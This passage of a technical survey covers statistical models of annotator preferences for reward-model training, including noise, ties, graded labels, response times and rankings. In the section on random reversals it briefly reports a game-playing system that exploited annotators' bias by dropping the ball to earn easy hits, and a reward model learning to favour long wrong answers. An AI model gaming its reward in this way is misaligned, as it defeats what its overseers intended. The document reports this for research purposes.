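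These were all players with their own records, whereas a reward model has to compute scores from text. A learned curve can fit one of the two worked examples from the previous section but not the other. When A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time, a curve that rises to 0.90 and then stays flat fits perfectly. When A beats B and C 51% of the time but B beats C 99% of the time, no curve that only rises or stays flat can fit. A's lead over C would have to be larger than B's lead over C, so A would have to beat C at least 99% of the time.

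### Four ways to get a comparison wrong

A link function describes how errors depend on the score gap, but annotators can go wrong for several reasons:

- Two answers are close in quality, so small disturbances decide the choice. These errors become rare as the gap grows.
- The annotator isn't paying attention or presses the wrong button. This can happen as often on an easy pair as on a hard one.
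- Some annotators are less skilled or more hurried than others, so they make more errors on the same pairs.
- Many annotators share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, and make the same mistake repeatedly.

The logistic and Gaussian curves describe errors on close pairs. Modelling the other errors requires more than these curves, and adding randomness can't correct a shared bias.

### A fixed rate of random answers

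Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained game-playing systems using people's choices between short video clips. They assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time and follow the Bradley-Terry rule otherwise:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the constant error probability to the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, which modelled annotators as answering at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the model implies that annotators get even the easiest pairs wrong 5% of the time.

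Allowing for random answers makes the loss from a surprising label much smaller. If A leads B by 5 points and the label favours B, the loss is 5.0 under Bradley-Terry and 2.9 with 10% random answers. At a gap of 10 points, the losses are 10.0 and 3.0. With 10% random answers, the loss never exceeds 3.0, because the model always gives each choice at least a 5% chance.

The effect on training is larger than one would expect from the losses. At a gap of 5, a reversed label narrows the gap with a weight of 0.99 under Bradley-Terry, enough to cancel about 148 correct labels. Under the fixed-rate model, the weight is 0.11, enough to cancel about 17. The fixed-rate model allows for random answers, so the most likely explanation of a very surprising label is that the annotator wasn't paying attention, and the scores hardly need to change.

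However, assuming a fixed error rate increases the score gaps that best fit the data. If annotators choose A over B 90% of the time, the best gap is 2.2 under Bradley-Terry and 2.8 with 10% random answers, because random answers account for some of the votes for B. At 95% agreement, Bradley-Terry gives a gap of 2.9, while the fixed-rate model has no finite best gap, a problem that arises under Bradley-Terry only when labels are unanimous. A fixed error rate protects against isolated mistakes but doesn't keep the scores small, so the gaps need another limit. Ibarz and colleagues also penalized large predicted rewards.

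Developers can't tell from pooled labels whether every annotator clicks at random 10% of the time or one in ten always does, since both give the same choice probabilities if annotators see similar pairs. To tell the difference, they need to record who gave each label. They could then discard or discount the careless annotators' labels, which is better than discounting everyone's equally.

### The rationality coefficient

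Researchers usually represent an annotator's overall reliability with a rationality coefficient, β, which multiplies the score gap:

P(A over B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

When β is 0, the annotator chooses either answer with equal probability. As β grows, the annotator becomes more likely to choose the higher-scoring answer, and in the limit always does. If A scores 1 point higher than the other answer, the chance of choosing A is 55% when β is 0.2, 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 5. In a random utility model, raising β is equivalent to making the disturbances smaller.

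Choices alone don't determine β, because scores of 2, 1 and 0 with β at 2 give the same probabilities as scores of 4, 2 and 0 with β at 1. Bradley-Terry training sets β to 1 and fits the scale of the scores to the choices, so noisier annotators produce scores that are closer together. If annotators with a β of 0.5 judge answers whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0, the fitted scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. After reinforcement learning with λ at 1, the ideal model then writes A 51% of the time, compared with 67% if it were trained on the true scores. Careless annotators therefore lead to a model that changes less, unless the developer lowers λ.

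Relative reliability is easier to estimate. If two annotators apply the same scores, and one prefers A to B 73% of the time and the other 88%, the second has twice the β of the first. But the second annotator might instead see a larger difference between the answers, and data from one pair can't show which explanation is right. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe models in which β varies with the question, since the same person may judge recipes well and legal arguments badly.

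Measuring β requires fixing the scale of the scores independently of the responses. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this by telling people which reward to pursue. They then found the β that best explained the responses and used it to infer an unknown reward from new responses. They collected five responses for each of four known rewards, then five for the unknown one.

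In simulated navigation tasks on a grid, they compared this estimate with the common default of 1 and with the true β. When the simulated person was very unreliable, using the estimate gave much better results than using the default, and nearly the same results as using the true β. This held whether the person gave feedback by comparing options, demonstrating the task or stopping a robot partway through it. Estimating β also helped in a study with real people.

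Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose either A or B is better by one point, with equal probability, and an annotator chooses A. If the annotator's β is 0.2, this label should raise the probability that A is better to 55%. Someone who assumes a β of 5 will raise it to 99.3%, and will be nearly certain of the wrong conclusion if the label is a mistake. Underestimating β slows learning because each label counts for less, but several correct labels can still lead to the right answer.

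These experiments restricted the possible rewards to 1,000 candidates, so rescaling the scores couldn't cancel out a wrong β. An ordinary reward model has no such restriction, and changing one β for the whole dataset would mainly rescale the scores. Calibration is also harder for text, because there are no essays with known true scores to give annotators. Questions with an answer key would show how often annotators are wrong, but not how their error rate changes with the score gap.

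The share of correct labels depends on β multiplied by the spread of true quality. Roughly tripling β would therefore produce the same rise from 67% to 84% that Sun and colleagues calculated for a wider spread. Developers can get this improvement by finding more careful annotators or by comparing answers that differ more in quality. The second option is often cheaper, but labels on very unequal pairs are little help in judging which of two good answers is better.

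### Why randomness can't represent a bias

Suppose a short answer, A, has a true score of 2 and a padded one, B, has a true score of 1.5. Annotators unknowingly give B an extra point for length, so they act as if the scores were 2 and 2.5. They choose A only 38% of the time.

No setting of β can make the model predict that people choose B more often than A while A's score stays above B's. If A scores higher, β times the gap can't be negative, so the predicted probability of choosing A is at least 50%. Adding a fixed rate of random answers moves the prediction towards 50% but never below it. Any model whose noise is equally likely to favour either answer has the same limit, so it can fit these choices only by scoring B higher.

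To correct the mistake, the model needs a term for the bias, such as a bonus for each extra hundred words. Developers estimate the bonus during training and remove it afterwards. But comparisons alone can't establish that the bonus reflects a bias. Some readers may want longer answers because they contain more information, and without the bonus the model's score would then leave out part of what makes an answer good.

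### Reversing labels on purpose

Ibarz and colleagues tested how much errors matter by taking a program that always preferred the clip with the better game score and making it give the wrong answer at various rates. They had measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their human annotators. Errors at that level had little effect in most of the nine games but were significantly harmful in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards in that game are rare, so in most pairs neither clip is better, and the system has few informative labels to learn from.

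Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did a similar experiment with language models. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models built on language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance was unaffected until they had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels.

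The detailed figures support a weaker claim. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. If a reward model originally ordered 70% of test pairs correctly, its accuracy would fall to 67% at the top of that range and 55% at the bottom. Since guessing gets 50% right, the larger drop would remove about three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. The worst result came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The chat version kept 92.7% on that dataset, but its developers had already used part of the data to train it.

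The mathematics of random reversals explains why the order can survive. If a share f of labels gets reversed, a real choice probability p becomes

new probability = f + (1 − 2f) × p.

With f at 0.3, a probability of 73% becomes 59%, 88% becomes 65% and 99.3% becomes 70%. As long as f is below one half, the same answer still wins most of the labels, but learning the order takes more data. Each probability's distance from 50% shrinks to 0.4 of its original size, so for close pairs, measuring the preference equally well takes about six times as many labels.

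Random errors distort the strength of preferences more than their order. In the same example, true gaps of 1, 2 and 5 become fitted gaps of 0.37, 0.63 and 0.83. The first gap shrinks to about a third of its size and the last to about a sixth. No single value of λ can correct this uneven shrinkage, so random errors can distort reinforcement learning even when they leave best-of-n selection unchanged.

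Reversals also add to the errors already in the data. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, reversing a random 30% of all labels leaves 40% wrong rather than 55%, because some reversals correct existing mistakes. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's dataset started with more noise than the others, because the predicted probabilities for it moved towards 50% after fewer reversals.

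### When more noise improves calibration

Shen and colleagues also measured calibration error. They grouped predictions by probability, compared each group's average prediction with how often the predicted answer won, and averaged the differences. For a model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, reversing 30% of the labels cut the error from 0.183 to 0.086.

The original model was probably overconfident on the test questions, which came from a separate benchmark, and adding noise to its training data moved its predictions towards 50%. This can improve calibration without making the model a better judge. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can achieve a perfect calibration score without learning anything. If every test pair appears in both orders, the first answer wins exactly half the time, so a model that always predicts 50% has no calibration error even though it can't rank any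 of the pairs. Calibration figures are therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

### Losses that ignore surprising labels

Reversing every label with the same probability is only one kind of noise. A model can allow the error rate to vary from pair to pair, which is more realistic because people make more mistakes on close calls. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a loss for this case, called Soft-TAC:

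loss = 1 − tanh(α × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and α sets how steep it is. The loss can't exceed 2, however surprising the label. If α is one half, it equals twice the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the rejected answer. This makes it easy to compare the influence of one reversed label under the different approaches:

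| Score gap before the reversed label | Bradley-Terry | With 10% random answers | Soft-TAC, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Bradley-Terry gives a label more weight in training the more it contradicts the model's prediction, whereas Soft-TAC concentrates on pairs the model is unsure about and gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. Soft-TAC's weighting helps when the model is right and the annotator has mislabelled the pair. But when the model is confidently wrong, the labels that could correct it also have little effect, which makes an early mistake harder to undo.

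Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α becomes very large, noisy labels lead to the same best solution as clean ones, provided that annotators are right more than half the time on every pair and that some available reward function matches all the clean labels. At very large α, the loss counts the labels that contradict the learned order. In the earlier example where A narrowly beats B but the logistic loss puts B first, this loss puts A first.

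In exchange, Soft-TAC discards information about how often annotators agree. Whether A wins 51% or 99% of its comparisons with B, the average loss keeps falling as A's reward advantage over B grows. A nearly even split would then have the same effect on reinforcement learning as an overwhelming preference, unless something else limited the reward gap.

In a simulated Moon landing, systems trained on 148 human preferences with Soft-TAC landed on the target 70% of the time, against 50% with the usual logistic loss, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Soft-TAC also produced no significant improvement in two simulated robot tasks, though one result came close.

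Soft-TAC did much better in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, where the task was to learn how strongly to reward progress along the track. Average lap times were 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC and 277.7 seconds with the logistic loss, and far fewer laps went unfinished with Soft-TAC. With the logistic loss, large corrections from misclassified pairs had kept the reward for progress from rising. But the researchers had labelled the pairs by lap time, so the misclassified pairs weren't human mistakes. The reward model had only one adjustable weight and couldn't fit every pair. The result is good evidence that a bounded loss helps when a simple model can't explain some of its data, and weaker evidence that it helps with careless annotators.

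### Do random reversals resemble human mistakes?

Random reversals are in one respect harsher than ordinary human error, because they affect easy and difficult pairs equally, while people make most of their mistakes when comparing answers of similar quality. At a score gap of 5, an annotator who follows the logistic model would choose the worse answer about once in 150 comparisons. With a 30% reversal rate, this rises to about 30% of comparisons. A reward model that performs well despite 30% random reversals should perform better with the same number of mistakes confined to answers of similar quality, where getting the order wrong also does less damage.

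In another respect, random reversals are much too mild a test, because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 200 of which contain a long wrong answer and a short correct one. Annotators choose the long answer in 160 of these and make no other mistakes. Then 16% of all labels are wrong, about half as many as in the 30% reversal test, yet a reward model trained on them will learn to prefer long wrong answers to short correct ones. If the same 160 errors were spread at random over the whole dataset, the labels would still favour the correct answer about 84% of the time in every kind of pair.

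A robust loss doesn't solve this problem. The proof for Soft-TAC requires annotators to be right more than half the time on each pair, but here they are right only 20% of the time on the pairs that matter. Lowering β may limit the damage by making the model less certain, which would fit Ghosal and colleagues' finding that estimating β helps even when people have systematic biases. But lowering β can't make the model rank the short answer first. A test set with the same bias would even give the model a higher score for repeating the error.

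Ibarz and colleagues could separate the two kinds of mistake because each game has a true score. Random errors at human rates had little effect in *Pong* and *Breakout*, yet in both games systems trained on human labels did clearly worse than those trained on the program's labels. The annotators had favoured clips in which the player hit the ball, even when this didn't lead to points, so the trained system sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although dying loses no points in the game, and the system became too passive to make progress. The human results came from few training runs, but random errors alone can't explain them.

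## Ties and strength of preference

Suppose someone grades three answers from 0 to 5 and gives A a 0, B a 5 and C a 4. If we had only asked this person to choose between pairs, the labels would show that B beat A and C, but not that B and C were close. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra, 2026) uses this example to show how much information win-or-lose labels discard.

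The Bradley-Terry model can partly recover strength of preference from how consistently people choose one response over the other, but only with many labels on the same pair or on similar ones. A single label pushes the two scores apart by the same amount whether the annotator found the chosen response barely better or far better.

### Three reasons for an even split

If half of the annotators choose A and half choose B, any of these could be the reason:

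- Tie: nobody sees a difference, so everyone picks at random.
- Indecision: annotators see differences but can't weigh them, or don't know enough to judge.
- Disagreement: half of them clearly prefer A and the other half clearly prefer B.

The Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of zero in all three cases. A "tie" button would distinguish disagreement from the other two, since people with clear preferences wouldn't press it. But undecided annotators might press it along with those who see a real tie, unless they also had a "can't tell" button. The difference matters because either answer will do if the pair is a real tie, whereas an expert might find a large difference between two answers that left ordinary annotators undecided.

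A comparison without a verdict doesn't always mean that the two options are equal. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, asked language models to compare texts and name the features on which the texts differed. They treated a feature the model didn't mention as a third outcome, alongside a win for either text, but warn that the omission may only mean the difference didn't stand out.

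### Two models of ties

In 1967 Rao and Kupper proposed that people can't perceive small differences. An annotator compares the two answers' noisy values, as in a random utility model, and declares a tie if they differ by less than a threshold θ:

P(A over B) = σ(gap − θ), P(B over A) = σ(−gap − θ), P(tie) = the remainder.

Davidson's 1970 model instead gives the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' strengths. With ν setting how common ties are,

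P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / T, P(tie) = ν × √(exp(r(A)) × exp(r(B))) / T,

where T = exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + ν × √(exp(r(A)) × exp(r(B))).

Take ν = 1. If the scores are equal, a win, a tie and a loss each have probability one third. If A scores 2 and C scores 0, their strengths are 7.39 and 1, and the tie's is 2.72. A therefore wins with probability 0.67, ties with probability 0.24 and loses with probability 0.09. Setting θ to 0.69 makes the Rao-Kupper model agree when the scores are equal, but the two models soon diverge:

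| Score gap | Davidson: win / tie / loss | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% |
| 2 | 66.5% / 24.5% / 9.0% | 78.7% / 15.0% / 6.3% |
| 5 | 91.8% / 7.5% / 0.6% | 98.7% / 1.0% / 0.3% |

If we knew the gap was 2, we could tell these models apart with fewer than 100 labels on that pair, whereas telling the logistic and Gaussian curves apart would take thousands.

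The choice of model also determines whether an analyst can safely drop ties. For a gap of 2, the odds of a win against a loss under Davidson's model are 7.39 to 1, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so dropping the ties still gives the right gap. Under the Rao-Kupper model the odds are 12.4 to 1, and dropping the ties turns gaps of 1, 2 and 5 into 1.31, 2.52 and 5.68. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) lists the preserved odds as an advantage of Davidson's approach and extends the approach to choices among more than two items.

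*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when all pairs meet equally often, Davidson's model ranks competitors as a league would with two points for a win and one for a tie. This is the same as ranking by average win rate with a tie counted as half a win, so the model has the earlier problem of answers gaining rank by beating weak opponents.

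*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies both models to language models, where ties are frequent. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted significantly worse on both measures than three simple rules: count a tie as a win for both sides, count it as half a win for each, or ignore it. This surprised the researchers, but the comparison may have been uneven, since Davidson's model has to predict ties as well as wins.

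Both models use one setting for the whole dataset, so they are poor at separating ties from disagreement. Suppose 90% of annotators call one evenly matched pair a tie, while on another pair half firmly prefer one option, half firmly prefer the other, and nobody calls it a tie. If both pairs have the same number of labels, the best fit predicts 45% ties for each.

### Training on ties

Developers often discard near-ties before training. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs with similar answers, and that the Qwen2 team paired only the best and worst of several answers. To study the effect of near-ties, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. For each sentence, they used the best and worst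 translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training, with the marginally better translation labelled as the winner, lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the starting model. Results for summarization were similar. The tied pairs also kept the trained model closer to the starting model, as the theory predicts, because the best fit to an evenly split pair leaves the odds between its two answers unchanged from the starting model.

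Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the tie models and marked the tied pairs as ties. They report that the tied pairs no longer reduced quality and still kept the model closer to its starting point. A tie label pulls the two scores together. With the settings in the table and a score gap of 2, the weight of this pull is 0.72 under Rao-Kupper and 0.29 under Davidson. Counting the tie as half a win for each answer in the Bradley-Terry loss gives 0.38, which lies between the two, so this shortcut is not unreasonable.

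However, no person had labelled any of these pairs a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a tie model in reward learning, but it also lacked human-labelled ties. RewardBench 2, a newer test set for reward models, includes a subset on ties, but it tests finished models and doesn't supply training labels.

### Grades of preference

Some datasets record how much better the annotator thinks an answer is. The standard statistical model for ordered grades, the ordered logit, assumes that the annotator perceives a noisy score gap and reports the interval it falls in. The boundaries between intervals are called cut points:

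P(this grade or a lower one) = σ(upper cut point of the grade − gap).

Suppose there are five grades, with cut points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The model then predicts these labels for A against another answer:

| Score gap | Far worse | Slightly worse | Tie | Slightly better | Far better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% | 11% | 32% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 88% |

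If win, tie and loss are the only grades, this is the Rao-Kupper model, as Arnaudo and colleagues point out.

A graded label can limit the gap as well as widen it. With these cut points, a single "slightly better" label fits best at a gap of 1.25, halfway between 0.5 and 2. Bradley-Terry would count the same label as a win, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite. A lone "far better" label still has no finite best-fitting gap.

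### Margins, weights and soft labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three adjustments that developers made by hand to the Bradley-Terry loss before anyone applied cut points to reward models.

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) subtracted a margin from the reward gap, so the loss became −log σ(gap − margin). In one version the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". HelpSteer2-Preference multiplied the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the stated strength, as if the strongest preferences had been entered three times. Other developers used soft labels, which treat a strong preference as, for example, a 95% chance that A wins and a slight one as a 75% chance.

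The ordered logit gives every possible label a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. The margin loss doesn't come from such a model. At a gap of 2, the four values of σ(gap − margin) for labels in A's favour already sum to 2.4. Each value can be read as the probability of a label at least that strong, so "slightly better" sets a lower limit on the gap but no upper one. Weighting the loss changes how much each label counts but doesn't model how annotators choose grades. Soft labels keep the Bradley-Terry model of choice, but the developer makes up the probabilities.

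The table shows how strongly one label widens (positive) or narrows (negative) the gap when A already leads by 2. The last row uses the cut points from the example above.

| Method | "Slightly better" | "Far better" |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margins of 1 and 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Soft labels of 75% and 95% | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Cut points | −0.32 | 0.50 |

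With margins or weights, a label that A is only slightly better than B still increases A's score relative to B's. Soft labels and cut points reduce the gap between the scores when it is too large for the stated preference.

### Testing learned cut points

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the cut points together with the scores. They have to penalize large cut points because, if the model puts every training pair in its correct interval, scaling up the scores and cut points together always reduces the loss.

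They trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets with seven grades of preference. The version with symmetric cut points, at equal distances either side of zero, did best overall. They compared it with margins, weights and soft labels on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public collections of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. These are average accuracies over the six combinations of model and dataset:

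| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cut points | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Weighted losses | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The advantage wasn't consistent. In five of the twelve comparisons, at least one of the hand-tuned methods did better, though not always the same one. All runs used a single random seed.

In a separate comparison on RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry training ordered 433 pairs wrongly and the cut-point model 282. On the pairs each model got wrong, the average gap in favour of the worse answer was 3.83 for Bradley-Terry and 0.50 for cut points, a fall of 87%. The lower number of errors is a real improvement, but the 87% fall in the gap may partly reflect the scale of the scores. The penalty on cut points also keeps the scores small, and dividing every score by four would shrink the average gap by 75% without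 changing any ranking.

The researchers also checked whether the model had learned strength of preference. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. They fitted cut points to the other reward models after training, and the best of these scored 16.1% and 48.7%. This is a weak baseline, since guessing uniformly at random among the seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time.

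In the last set of tests, the symmetric model was trained on corrupted labels. One version moved labels one grade up or down at random, and the other replaced labels with random grades.

| Share of labels corrupted | RewardBench, moved one grade | RewardBench, random grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

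Afsharrad and colleagues describe the one-grade moves as systematic errors and conclude that the cut points compensate for them. But the moves go up and down equally often, so they don't simulate an annotator who always exaggerates. They also never reverse a preference. If moving every label by one grade doesn't reduce benchmark accuracy, the exact grade probably contributed little to it.

The model tolerates random grades reasonably well, but the researchers didn't test the other methods on corrupted labels, so we can't tell whether cut points make a model more robust. Accuracy also rose by nearly four points when the share of labels moved increased from 75% to 100%, presumably by chance, and many of the differences between methods are no larger than that.

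### A distribution over quality grades

Cut points put grades on the comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts them on each answer. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives a probability to every quality grade from 1 to 9, using the language model's own probabilities for those digits as the next word. A beats B if a grade drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

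P(A over B) = sum over grades s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s).

If A is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and B a 6 or a 7, A gets the higher grade 75% of the time and both get a 7 the other 25%. Training maximizes the probability that the chosen answer gets the higher grade, so equal grades count as a failure rather than an outcome to predict. Each answer's final score is its average grade, here 7.5 for A and 6.5 for B.

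This is a random utility model in which the disturbances can have a different shape for each answer, so it can fit the earlier example where A beats B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time. No link function can fit that example. For instance, A could get a grade of 9 with probability 0.51 and 1 otherwise, B could always get a 6, and C could get a 4 with probability 0.99 and a 7 otherwise. These grades reproduce all three win rates, and B ranks first with an average grade of 6, compared with 5.1 for A and 4.0 for C.

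But if we change B's grade to 3 and C's to 2 or 4, the win rates stay the same and A now ranks first. Comparisons alone therefore don't determine the grades or their averages.

The paper's remedy is to label some answers as good, normal or bad and train the model to grade them 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively, which supplies the fixed scale that comparisons lack. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad answers chosen by experts, a model trained without these labels mostly scored good answers above 5 and bad ones below. Training with the labels moved the scores towards the two ends of the scale.

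The researchers trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 comparisons. In the fairest test of the method, they kept the same 32-billion-parameter model but swapped in the Bradley-Terry loss, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. Adding quality labels to the 32-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on questions with checkable answers from 66.1% to 67.3%, but slightly lowered its average over all four benchmarks. The researchers suspect that these labels, which came mostly from an AI system, were noisy.

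They got clearer results with 31,000 role-playing examples, mixed with an equal amount of general data. Here they also compared their models with a Bradley-Terry model that used margins:

| Method | Pairs ordered correctly | Top-scoring answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| Grade distribution | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| Grade distribution with quality labels | 75.8% | 55.8% |

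Without quality labels, the grade distribution was about as good as the margin method. Adding the labels cut calibration error on RewardBench, measured on the three quality levels, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking people how good an answer is, rather than only which of two answers is better.

### What response times reveal

Asking for grades takes extra effort, but an interface can record how long each choice takes for free. Psychologists often explain choice times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option by a set amount. A larger difference in value makes the evidence build up faster. In the simplest version, the choice follows the logistic curve and the average decision time is

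time at a gap of zero × tanh(gap/2) / (gap/2).

At a gap of 2, the choice takes 76% as long as at a gap of zero. At a gap of 5 it takes 39% as long, and at a gap of 10 it takes 20% as long. The better answer wins more than 99% of the time at both 5 and 10, so decision time can help distinguish large gaps when the choices themselves hardly differ.

In practice, some people are slow at everything and long answers take longer to read. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by comparing times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from one annotator. Their method has three steps:

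1. Sort the comparisons in each group from the fastest choice to the slowest.
2. Add a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the end of the list.
3. Train the reward model so that its score gaps, each measured as chosen minus rejected, make this order likely.

The Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of an order by picking the items one at a time, each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Here the items are comparisons, and each comparison's score is its predicted gap. Suppose an annotator made one fast and one slow choice, with predicted gaps of 2 and 1. The order then has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, which gives a loss of 0.72. If the predicted gaps were swapped, the loss would be 1.53. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases because it ignores time. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry exactly. Any other sign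 of strength, such as stated strength or agreement between annotators, can replace time.

To measure whether a model has learned strength of preference, the researchers correlate the sizes of the true and predicted score gaps across many pairs. If three items have true scores of 2, 1 and 0 and learned scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, the model ranks them correctly, but the correlation is only 0.54.

On simulated data, where the true scores were known, ResponseRank learned strength better than Bradley-Terry and matched its performance with 61% to 83% of the data. The simulated response times depended on the gap between scores, so the result shows that the method can use a good signal if there is one.

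The test on human labels used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged language-model answers, with four labels for each comparison. Response times didn't help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this was because annotators also had to rate several qualities and explain their choices, which obscured the time spent choosing. Ranking by stated strength of preference ("slight" or "clear") raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Ranking by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points and matched Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer comparisons. However, measuring agreement requires several labels for each comparison.

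Random rankings also improved accuracy over the main Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's test questions, so part of the benefit there came from the training method itself. That improvement didn't carry over to RewardBench 2.

### Is one person's "far better" another's "slightly better"?

Pooling graded labels assumes that annotators use the grades in the same way. Suppose one annotator says "far better" when the perceived gap exceeds 1, and another only when it exceeds 3. At a true gap of 2, the first says "far better" 73% of the time and the second 27%. If the first labels recipes and the second labels legal answers, a preference model with one shared cut point at 2 will fit these rates with a gap of 3 for recipes and 1 for legal answers. Reinforcement learning would then change the language model too much on recipes and too little on law.

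Kaufmann and colleagues simulated groups that each responded at a different speed. A method that converted response times directly into preference gaps, ignoring these differences in speed, did worse than Bradley-Terry, which does not use times at all. ResponseRank did only slightly better than Bradley-Terry when everyone was put in a single ranking.

Separate cut points for each annotator would help with graded labels, but Afsharrad and colleagues fitted one set for everyone. Separate cut points need a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person. Ranking each annotator's preferences by strength requires less data, but it only shows which of that person's preferences were stronger. It can't show whether one person cares more than another, so it can't determine when a minority with strong preferences should outweigh a majority with weak ones.

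Differences between prompts are harder to remove, because stated strength, speed and agreement can measure different things even for one person. With the two copies that differ only by a spelling mistake, people would choose the clean copy quickly and almost unanimously, which would suggest a large gap. But most people, if asked, would call it only slightly better.

The ordered logit also can't represent a small difference that everyone notices, because it uses one number for both the size of the difference and how reliably people notice it. With the cut points used earlier, the probability of "slightly better" peaks at only 36%, at a gap of 1.25, where the model also predicts that 15% of annotators will prefer the copy with the mistake.

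## Ranking several answers at once

Reading an answer is most of the work of judging it. An annotator who ranks four answers reads four texts and gives a preference for all six pairs, whereas judging those pairs separately could mean reading twelve texts. Developers have therefore often asked for rankings. They can fit a model of the whole order to the rankings or split them into pairs for the Bradley-Terry model.

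### Picking the best answer that remains

ResponseRank used the Plackett-Luce model to put comparisons in order. Applied to answers, the model assumes that the annotator picks the best one, then the best of those remaining, until one is left:

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))].

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.67. B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the full order has probability 0.49. These are the probabilities of all six orders:

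| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% |
| B, A, C | 21.6% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% |
| B, C, A | 2.9% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% |

The probabilities of the three orders with A above B add up to 73.1%, exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, and the other pairs match too. The same six probabilities result if each answer's score gets its own single draw of Gumbel noise and the annotator sorts the answers by their totals.

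The Plackett-Luce model assumes that people rank from the top down, picking the best remaining answer at each step. An annotator who instead discarded the worst remaining answer at each step, using the same exponential rule with the signs of the scores reversed, would put C last 67% of the time, compared with 70% under Plackett-Luce.

### Favourites, extremes and full rankings

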